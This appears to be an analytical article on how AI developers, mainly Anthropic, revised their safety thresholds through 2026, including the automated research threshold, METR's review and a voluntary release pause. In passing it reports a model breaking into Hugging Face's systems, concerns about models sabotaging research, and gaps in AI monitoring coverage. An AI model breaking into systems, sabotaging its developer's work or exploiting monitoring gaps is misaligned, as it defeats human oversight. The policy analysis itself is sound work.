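| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Wording, tighter | Same | Progress could outpace testing |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Wording, tighter | ASL-3 not yet in force | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
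| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Test, looser | One or two months before ASL-3 came into force | Thresholds don't group naturally into levels |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Consequence, looser | Same month as ASL-3 came into force | The threats at this level don't warrant it |
| February 2026 | Many future safeguards become recommendations to the industry, and the pause commitment goes | Consequence, looser | Two weeks after Anthropic called its AI research threshold increasingly hard to rule out | Risk depends on all developers, and thresholds proved ambiguous |
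| February 2026 | New sabotage threshold and regular Risk Reports | Wording and procedure, tighter | – | More openness about risk |
| February 2026 | Radiological and nuclear weapons leave the list | Wording, looser | – | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Wording, direction not stated | – | To track the threat better |

The autonomy threshold covered a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic said it chose this ability in 2023 as a placeholder while it worked out which threats mattered. By October 2024 it no longer thought that the ability, at the level first set, needed ASL-3 safeguards. The change corrected the threshold and also relaxed it, but Anthropic made it while it judged its models to be below the thresholds for harmful capabilities, and it added the AI research threshold in the same revision.

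With that revision, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had not followed the letter of its first policy. Two were the replaced tasks and the weak test techniques described earlier. Anthropic had also finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in the model's scale.

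The new policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. In both cases Anthropic responded to breaking a rule by relaxing it. The lapses were small and Anthropic had respectable reasons, since the three-day delay gave staff time to improve the tests and nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. But a rule doesn't constrain a company much if the company can loosen it after breaking it. Anthropic did at least publish the lapses alongside the new text, whereas WHO staff in 2009 deleted a sentence without noting the change.

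### Two changes in the spring of 2025

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level while its models were still at the level below. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards that May, about when the old promise would have required tests for the next level. The March update described several abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, so outsiders knew roughly what the company would look for, but not how it would test for it.

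The amendment of 14 May concerned insiders, people such as employees who already have access to a company's systems. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets out which kinds of thief the company must be able to stop from taking a model's weights. It already exempted the company from stopping the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised.

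It argued that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers at this level. The weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could carry out a theft. In AI research, the main worry was that the model would sabotage the company's work, which could happen without any theft.

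The argument about weapons has a gap, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone a copy without safeguards. Under the amendment, a security system that failed the old standard because of insiders could pass the new one. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and it may have been, but it came in the month the company first had to meet the standard. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog whether it could have met the old version.

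### OpenAI drops two tiers and a category

The table shows the main changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI replaces four tiers with High and Critical | Wording and consequence, mixed | Each tier should map to specific commitments |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion | Wording, looser | Other policies would cover it |
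| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Consequence, looser | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpens its CCL definitions | Wording, unclear | To reserve the strictest rules for critical threats |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds tracked levels | Wording, tighter | To cover harm that is significant but not severe |
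| August 2026 | OpenAI announces another rewrite | Not yet known | The old text no longer fits current systems |

OpenAI's first framework, mostly written by December 2023, had four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company dropped Low and Medium in 2025. Few requirements depended on those two tiers, so dropping them fits the principle that a framework needs only as many tiers as it has responses. But they had let outsiders see a model's rating rise before anyone had to act. A year later, Google added a tier below its main thresholds.

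The change also affected what OpenAI could release. The company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, but it would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger (Fortune, 2025). The change may be smaller than it appears, because if the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, a model with High abilities and strong enough safeguards could have met it too.

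OpenAI loosened its treatment of persuasion. The company now handles it through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the new framework covers only threats that OpenAI identifies as plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and whose harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. Mass persuasion fits these criteria badly because it is hard to measure and would probably work slowly. A model can therefore become far more persuasive without reaching any of OpenAI's tiers, while Google's framework still has a threshold for manipulation.

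Outsiders who want to check such edits have to compare the full documents. The same blogger warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, which is incomplete. Anthropic does better by publishing a changelog and redlines (copies that mark every altered word). As of May 2026, its update page had redlines for most of the smaller revisions but not for the two largest, in October 2024 and February 2026. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, however.

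### The competitor clause

OpenAI's clause about rivals keeps the tiers the same but lets the company reduce the safeguards they require. OpenAI could rate a model High and then require weaker safeguards than usual because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Fortune interpreted the clause as covering even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one.

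The marginal-risk argument described earlier supports such a clause, but if several companies adopt it, each can lower its safeguards in response to the others. Suppose three companies each require ten safeguards, and one releases a model with only six. The other two may then reduce their own safeguards to six without breaking their policies. If one of them later releases a model with four, the rest can follow again. The least careful company sets the standard for all three, and the clause doesn't require any of them to restore the safeguards they dropped.

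Anthropic has a rule that works in the other direction. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and it could do the same at comparable or lower cost, it promises a significant effort to match or exceed that standard. But it doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up, and the rule doesn't cover expensive safeguards, however effective they are.

### Writing the rules for Critical after a model got there

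In April 2025 the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities. The framework required safeguards that would sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but left the details for later. About 16 months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical tier, so it had to work out those details when it already had the model.

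OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was doing so because models were now approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI rated Astra under the existing text, so it didn't avoid the label by changing the definition, although the timing makes it look that way. A useful check on the replacement is whether it would place lighter requirements on a model like Astra.

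OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity on every token (a small piece of text). The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as its model Sol.

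OpenAI had not been running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for any framework that bases the strength of its safeguards on the company's own estimate of a model's ability. If the estimate is too low, the safeguards will be too weak, even if nobody has changed a definition or ignored a rule.

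### What "sharper" definitions can do

Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". A sharper definition can loosen the framework for models near the threshold by excluding borderline cases. It can also tighten the framework by making it harder to argue that a model falls below the threshold. Whether this change loosened or tightened the framework depends on which cases it reclassified, and we can't tell that from the word "sharpened" alone.

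The same update tightened the procedure by requiring Google's staff to decide explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based on a systematic search for risks and a full analysis of the model's abilities. On 17 April 2026, Google added tracked levels, which brought less severe harms into the framework and may cover some cases that the sharper definitions left out.

### Anthropic's case for the 2026 rewrite

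Anthropic made the largest revision of the three companies with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the two lists described earlier, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. The plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation.

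Anthropic argued in the post announcing the change that its original plan had partly failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.

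Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. But it had a weak case for asking governments to impose costs on a whole industry when it wasn't sure its own models had passed the threshold.

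Anthropic also argued that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. The top level on the security scale created by RAND, an American research organisation, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. RAND described that level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

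The most disputed part of the case is the competition argument mentioned earlier, that the least careful developers would set the pace if Anthropic paused alone. Anthropic added that it would then lose its ability to do safety research. An invented example shows what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose three developers add to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the careful one by 1 percentage point and the other two by 5 points each.

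| What happens | Careful developer | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| The careful one pauses and the others don't change | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| The careful one pauses and the others get more reckless | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| The careful one pauses and the others take fright | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A pause by the careful company increases the total only if it makes the others more dangerous by more than the 1 point it removes. Anthropic's chief executive describes how this might happen in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals then become much more interested in that practice. He thinks a leading company has the most influence of this kind, so a company that fell behind would lose some of it. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which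 counts against staying in the lead.

The scenario in the last row of the table is also possible, because a costly pause would be a credible sign that a company believed its own warnings. Nobody has measured how rivals would react, so the argument from competition depends on a guess. Anthropic has a commercial interest in guessing that a pause would make things worse.

### A conditional promise

Critics objected that Anthropic had made a firm promise and then withdrawn it. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the rewritten policy broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Someone who had joined Anthropic or publicly defended it because it had promised to stop when necessary would have good reason to feel misled.

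Earlier versions of the promise had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause, which then allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic’s thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* faults the company for failing to correct that impression.

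Anthropic changed its policy's default in 2026, though both the old and new versions depend on what competitors do. The old version started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if rivals lagged behind. The new one starts from more modest plans and adds obligations if rivals are careful or far behind. These added obligations apply only to models past the automated research threshold.

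| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy from October 2024 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Follows its own plans |
| All those at that level have strong safeguards | Keeps the required safeguards or pauses | Matches or exceeds theirs, and delays if necessary |
| None will get there soon | Keeps the required safeguards or pauses | Makes a strong argument that the risk is contained, and delays if necessary |
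| It can't tell | Keeps the required safeguards or pauses | Uses its judgment, with no duty to delay |

The bottom row matters most, because companies keep much of their safety work private. Anthropic writes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the stronger safeguards when it was uncertain about rivals, but the new policy mostly leaves it free to proceed. The obligation in the second row also applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

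### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, had a "rather negative" first reaction to the rewrite, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company can expect headlines and perhaps a regulator's attention if it breaks a public promise to pause, but probably less of both if it publishes a report admitting high risk and explains why it went ahead.

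They became more positive as they studied the document, and they compared three things Anthropic could have done:

- **Keep the promise and pause.** Anthropic would then have fallen behind other developers.
- **Keep the promise and use the escape clause.** The company would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
- **Drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.** They preferred this option, since they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow.

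They valued the new Risk Reports, partly because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also liked the roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

Williams and Freund's comparison is fair, but it omits a fourth option, which was to keep the promise in a narrower form. Elsewhere in the article, they suggest some measures that a narrower promise could have included. Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. These promises would have burdened the company much less than a pause and would have bound it whatever its rivals did.

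They also worried that other companies would cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments without adding anything in return. They thought Anthropic's own argument required it to do more on regulation. If no company can be careful unless its competitors are too, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them, and Anthropic should push for one harder than it had.

Some later events were closer to their hopes than to their fears. In the April revision, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then determined that it met its automated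 research threshold.

The pause is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without a binding promise to do so. However, it applies only to releases, while the old commitment also covered training. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

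### The smaller edits of 2026

After the rewrite, Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July. The April 29 version let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began requiring public notice of any cuts to a published Risk Report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the completely uncut version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

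The May change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is harder to classify. Anthropic explains in its changelog only that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern", which could mean that the threshold now covers more models or fewer. The weapons threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, whereas the current one concerns a model that replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team. A state that already employs such specialists might gain little from a model that met the new threshold. So a model could meet one definition without meeting the other, and neither can be called stricter.

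Anthropic now reports such edits alongside its risk assessments. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. A reader checking whether a model stayed below a threshold can therefore see in the same document that the threshold has changed.

### What pushes companies to revise

Companies acknowledge competition more readily than any other reason for changing their thresholds. Anthropic made it the main argument for the 2026 rewrite of its policy, and OpenAI included a clause about it in its framework. Cost is closely related, because a safeguard is easier to afford when rivals have to pay for it too. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, and it changed the policy before it had to attempt the more expensive levels above.

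When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a cautious company acts as if it had and may pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If this happens often enough, the company has a reason to move the threshold or weaken the requirements it triggers. Williams and Freund describe a related problem that Anthropic recognised in its old policy. Because a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Weaker requirements reduce that incentive, so they can make a company more honest about whether its models have reached a threshold.

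The changelog never gives a release date as a reason for a change, so the only evidence that releases influenced the changes is timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied the standard, and dropped its promise about future tests a month or two earlier. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks after acknowledging that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds.

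Such coincidences are common when companies release models often. If a company releases a model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has a 47% chance of falling within two weeks of a release, before or after (28 days out of 60). One such revision is therefore almost no evidence of motive. The timing can also be innocent, because people tend to find the faults in a rule when they are about to apply it. The WHO's critics faced the same difficulty until the review committee got access to internal minutes. No outside body has published a comparable inquiry into why an AI company changed a threshold.

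The thresholds that Anthropic added in 2024 and 2025 mostly named abilities it did not think its models had yet. In the same period, it loosened obligations that already applied or soon would, such as the testing schedule and the ASL-3 security standard. Promising safeguards for a distant model is easier than providing them for the next one, so one would expect this pattern from a company under commercial pressure, even if each reason it gave was sincere.

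Exceptions include OpenAI, which tightened its monitoring as Astra approached the top tier, and Anthropic, which held back new models in November 2026 when no rule in its policy clearly required it. But both companies announced these steps without adding them to their frameworks, and could reverse them without revising any threshold.

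## What happened when Anthropic approached its automated research threshold in 2026?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its automated research threshold. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can also be met by progress that Anthropic expects from models it hasn't built yet. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold three times since February, and the last rewrite, in July, made it harder to meet.

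### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024 with two tests, and meeting either was enough to reach it. The replacement test was met if AI could do the work of a researcher at the company, and the speed test was met if the pace of AI progress had doubled. In March 2025 Anthropic turned the tests into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, without changing what either required.

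| Version | Replacement test | Speed test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Growth in one year equals two average years of 2018–2024 | New |
| March 2025 | Same | Same | None on the lines themselves |
| February 2026 | No separate test | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replacement looser, speed open to two readings |
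| April 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Progress is, or will be, double the rate expected without significant help from AI | Speed could go either way |
| July 2026 | Same | Progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | Looser |

The clearest relaxation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stopped using an entry-level researcher as the benchmark. The new threshold was AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that could do a junior researcher's job but nothing harder would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

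In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) reinstated the replacement test with a much higher threshold. To meet it, AI must be able to replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at no more than five times their cost.

In the same edit, Anthropic changed the baseline for the speed test, which had been the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Outsiders could study that period, but nobody can observe the new baseline, which is the pace Anthropic would expect today if AI contributed little to research. Anthropic also added a requirement that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. Read literally, the 2024 text had no such requirement, so a company could have met the speed test just by buying enough chips.

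The July version kept all this and added another comparison, with the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could lead" to this.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic measures progress by growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

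The same figures show why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress. Suppose AI lets researchers achieve two years of efficiency gains in one, while the supply of chips grows as usual. Efficiency then rises ninefold and computing power threefold, for 27-fold growth in total. That is 1.5 times the normal pace, well short of the threshold. With the same supply of chips, researchers would have to triple the pace of efficiency gains to reach 81-fold growth.

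In 2024 Anthropic had estimated past growth by multiplying a 4.2-fold yearly increase in computing power by 2.8 for better algorithms and by 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The result was about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which the company rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have put the trigger at about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200-fold.

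The number was shaky, but outsiders could at least dispute it. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and the 9 and 81 in the current version are only illustrative.

### Which way the line moved

Three hypothetical cases show how the wordings differ. They set the average pace of 2018–2024 at 1 and leave out the conditions about the cause and about further acceleration.

| Situation | Pace expected without AI | Fastest sustained pace without AI | Actual pace | 2024 wording | April 2026 | July 2026 |
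|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Not met (needs 2) | Met (needs 1.4) | Not met (needs 3) |
| More chips do most of the work | 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Met (needs 2) | Not met (needs 4) | Not met (needs 4) |
| AI does most of the work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Met (needs 2) | Met (needs 3) | Met (needs 3) |

The April edit could make the threshold easier or harder to meet, depending on how fast the field would have moved without AI. The July edit could only make it harder, because it kept the April comparison and added another.

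The July wording is in fact the strictest of the five. Progress that doubles the fastest pace on record must also double the average pace of 2018–2024, so whatever meets the July speed test would have met the older ones too. (The 2024 text measured the world's most capable model and the current one measures "aggregate capabilities", so the match isn't perfect.)

Anthropic gave the case in the table's first row as its reason for the July edit. In that case, progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools. The company excluded it because such a trend might continue without accelerating. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

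The new comparison also depends on how Anthropic explains past speedups. Suppose the field ran at a pace of 1 until 2024 and 1.5 in 2025. If the 2025 speedup had nothing to do with AI and lasted long enough to count, the company now needs a pace of at least 3 to reach the threshold. If AI caused much of the speedup, 2025 drops out of the comparison, and a pace of 2 may be enough.

### The August Risk Report

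Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The July revision allowed this gap by letting a report's coverage stop up to 30 days before publication. The February version had required a report to cover all models in public use when it was published.

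Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to a passage Zinner quotes. The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had causes other than AI, but believed its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" up to July.

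That last remark matters for judging the July edit, because a fast trend sustained by AI is close to the case Anthropic had just excluded, in which AI offsets a slowdown.

The evidence on replacing researchers was more concrete. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes CoBench, a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5, a released model, scored 50.3%, and an internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These scores understate how much everyday work the models could do, because the test leaves out problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, and a model could reach 85% without being able to choose what to work on.

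However, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, a lead thezvi estimated at about a month of progress. The speed test measures general progress, so a model that is much better at research but only slightly better at everything else may have little effect on the result until its successors appear.

On paper, the threshold also covers other fields where fast progress could be dangerous, such as energy, robotics and weapons. But Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research, and it had little evidence about the other fields. Its evidence on robotics came from one interviewee, who estimated a 10% speedup.

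Anthropic described the doubling as a potential early warning of a much larger and more dangerous acceleration, in which effective compute would grow between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Even the low end of that range equals more than three years of growth at the baseline rate of ninefold a year.

The finding changed little in practice at the time. Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

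### METR's figure of 1.97

METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report in May. On 5 November it published a review of the August report's section on automated research, having seen the unredacted version.

METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. By its calculation, as Zinner reports, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline from the policy's example, the difference from 2 is small:

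| Pace compared with baseline | Growth in one year | Time to make two years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 24 months |
| 1.5 | 27-fold | 16 months |
| 1.97 | 76-fold | 12.2 months |
| 2 | 81-fold | 12 months |

"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. A reader in August could not have known that the company was, by its own figures, within a week of making two years' progress in one year.

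METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but said that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible because an estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by more than 0.03 in either direction. The speed test also has conditions that cannot be checked from a growth figure, including whether automation plausibly caused the speedup and whether more acceleration seems likely.

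On the same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The two documents were the best evidence outsiders had on the question, but the figure of 1.97 was for a date nearly four months earlier.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a prospectus that describes the risks of the business. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on AI research:

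- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** It stated that it had determined that it met the threshold. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

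Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because its speed test covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". The 2024 version already covered growth that the company "observed or projected".

Expectations are worth taking into account because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after someone has trained and tested the faster-improving models. By then the research behind those models is finished, so a company that waits for benchmarks will decide late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

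In the system card published with Mythos 5.2 and dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that a judgment about one model and a judgment about where the company's research is heading can both be right.

The determination appeared in a prospectus, which is an odd place for it. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so the lawyers may have wanted the statement there as soon as the company had decided. But people who follow AI safety are more likely to check the policy page.

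### Would the older wordings have been met sooner?

If Anthropic had kept its old test, it would probably have had to declare it met at some point in 2026, and quite possibly before November. The entry-level researcher is the clearest case. Anthropic had already found this threshold hard to rule out for Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was a big jump over that model. By the August report, according to thezvi, substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers thought that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months.

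The speed test is harder to judge because outsiders have too few of the figures. Since the July wording is the strictest, Anthropic should have met the older wordings no later than the July one. The 2024 wording also counted a speedup from any cause, including the one in 2025 that Anthropic attributes to factors other than AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap between meeting the older wordings and meeting the July one was a week or half a year.

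Anthropic had also shifted the burden of proof. Under the May 2025 version, it had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having passed it. Since 2026, the threshold has counted as met only when the company determines that it is. Anthropic would have struggled to meet the older requirement in August, given the factor of 1.97 and its own admission that its confidence was falling. The newer rule allowed it to report that it had not met the threshold and continue.

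### Redefinition, correction or a threshold honoured?

The July edit was a redefinition after the fact in the sense used here. Anthropic changed the wording one week before the date by which METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold, and the new wording excluded a case that resembled Anthropic's own. The edit was also a relaxation, because it could only make the threshold harder to meet.

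The edit may also have been a correction. If the threshold is meant to detect AI accelerating its own progress, a steady pace is weak evidence of that, whatever keeps it steady. Anthropic published the edit with its reasoning and identified the case that would no longer count.

This reasoning is incomplete, because runaway growth isn't the only danger when AI takes over research. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work. If AI contributes half of a laboratory's progress, the staff may no longer understand much of the laboratory's work, even if overall progress is no faster than last year. Such a case would have met the threshold as worded in April, but not as worded in July.

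The November determination counts against the suspicion that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid the label. Four months after the edit, the company declared the stricter version met, based on expectations when it could have waited for observations. It still listed the July version as current on 2 December, so it had not rewritten the threshold in the three weeks after meeting it. The edit delayed the determination by at most about four months, if at all.

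In August thezvi had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company like Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepted that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so when the rule is about to apply. He argued that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release something will always find reasons not to count it. The July edit fits his prediction fairly well, but the November determination doesn't.

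The three readings disagree more about the threshold's purpose than about the facts. Anthropic treats it as an early warning, whose wording it should improve until it identifies the right event. METR tested the company's figures against the wording and found the result too close to call. For thezvi, the threshold is a promise that loses its value if the company adjusts it whenever it fits badly. On the evidence, Anthropic honoured the threshold in November after loosening it in July. Honouring it was also easier than it would have been a year earlier, because the company had by then removed the most burdensome consequences.

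### What the redactions hide

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online, so anyone can compare the five wordings of the threshold. Most of the evidence that the company had met the latest wording is private.

According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on "forecasts of metrics for future models", among other material. A sceptic would most want to see these, because the November determination is based on forecasts. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made the determination cautiously, well before the doubling, or late.

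Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is fair for detailed forecasts, since they might show rivals what research is working, but it is less convincing for summary figures. METR was able to publish the factor of 1.97 in November, so Anthropic could presumably have printed it in August in place of "less than a factor of 2". Rivals would probably learn little more if Anthropic also published one number, with a date, for the acceleration it now expects.

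### What followed from meeting it

Anthropic's plans call for several measures once the threshold is met. The company is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, and examine its models systematically for dangerous goals. Its own testers must also become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its Risk Reports are to describe progress on each measure, with outside review.

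In August thezvi judged that Anthropic was not close to having all of this in place. It calls the logging plan "eyes on everything", but its monitoring still had large gaps. One AI monitor read outputs from the most common agent tools, but not the prompts. Another read both, but only in a quarter of the exchanges where common coding agents might do something consequential. Staff reviewed about 50 flagged sessions a week. The company logged most of the traffic it didn't monitor.

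In May Anthropic also delayed the security projects, moving the target for their first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that it could put the resources into another safety goal that it thought would do more good in the short run. It doubted that isolated networks, one of the ideas for stopping the strongest attackers, would be feasible within one or two years.

The consequences were heavier under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required at least security against state-backed thieves once AI dramatically sped up progress. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that requirement and the commitment to pause. According to thezvi, Anthropic was still protecting its model weights at ASL-3 in August.

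The way Anthropic met the threshold leaves some of its remaining duties unclear. For instance, the rule requiring outside review of some Risk Reports applies to reports covering a model past this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. Its duty to delay development when it is clearly ahead of its rivals is broader, because it also covers a model the company "will imminently develop".

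On 10 November Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Twenty days later it paused the general release of new advanced models, a step that went beyond anything in its plans for this threshold.

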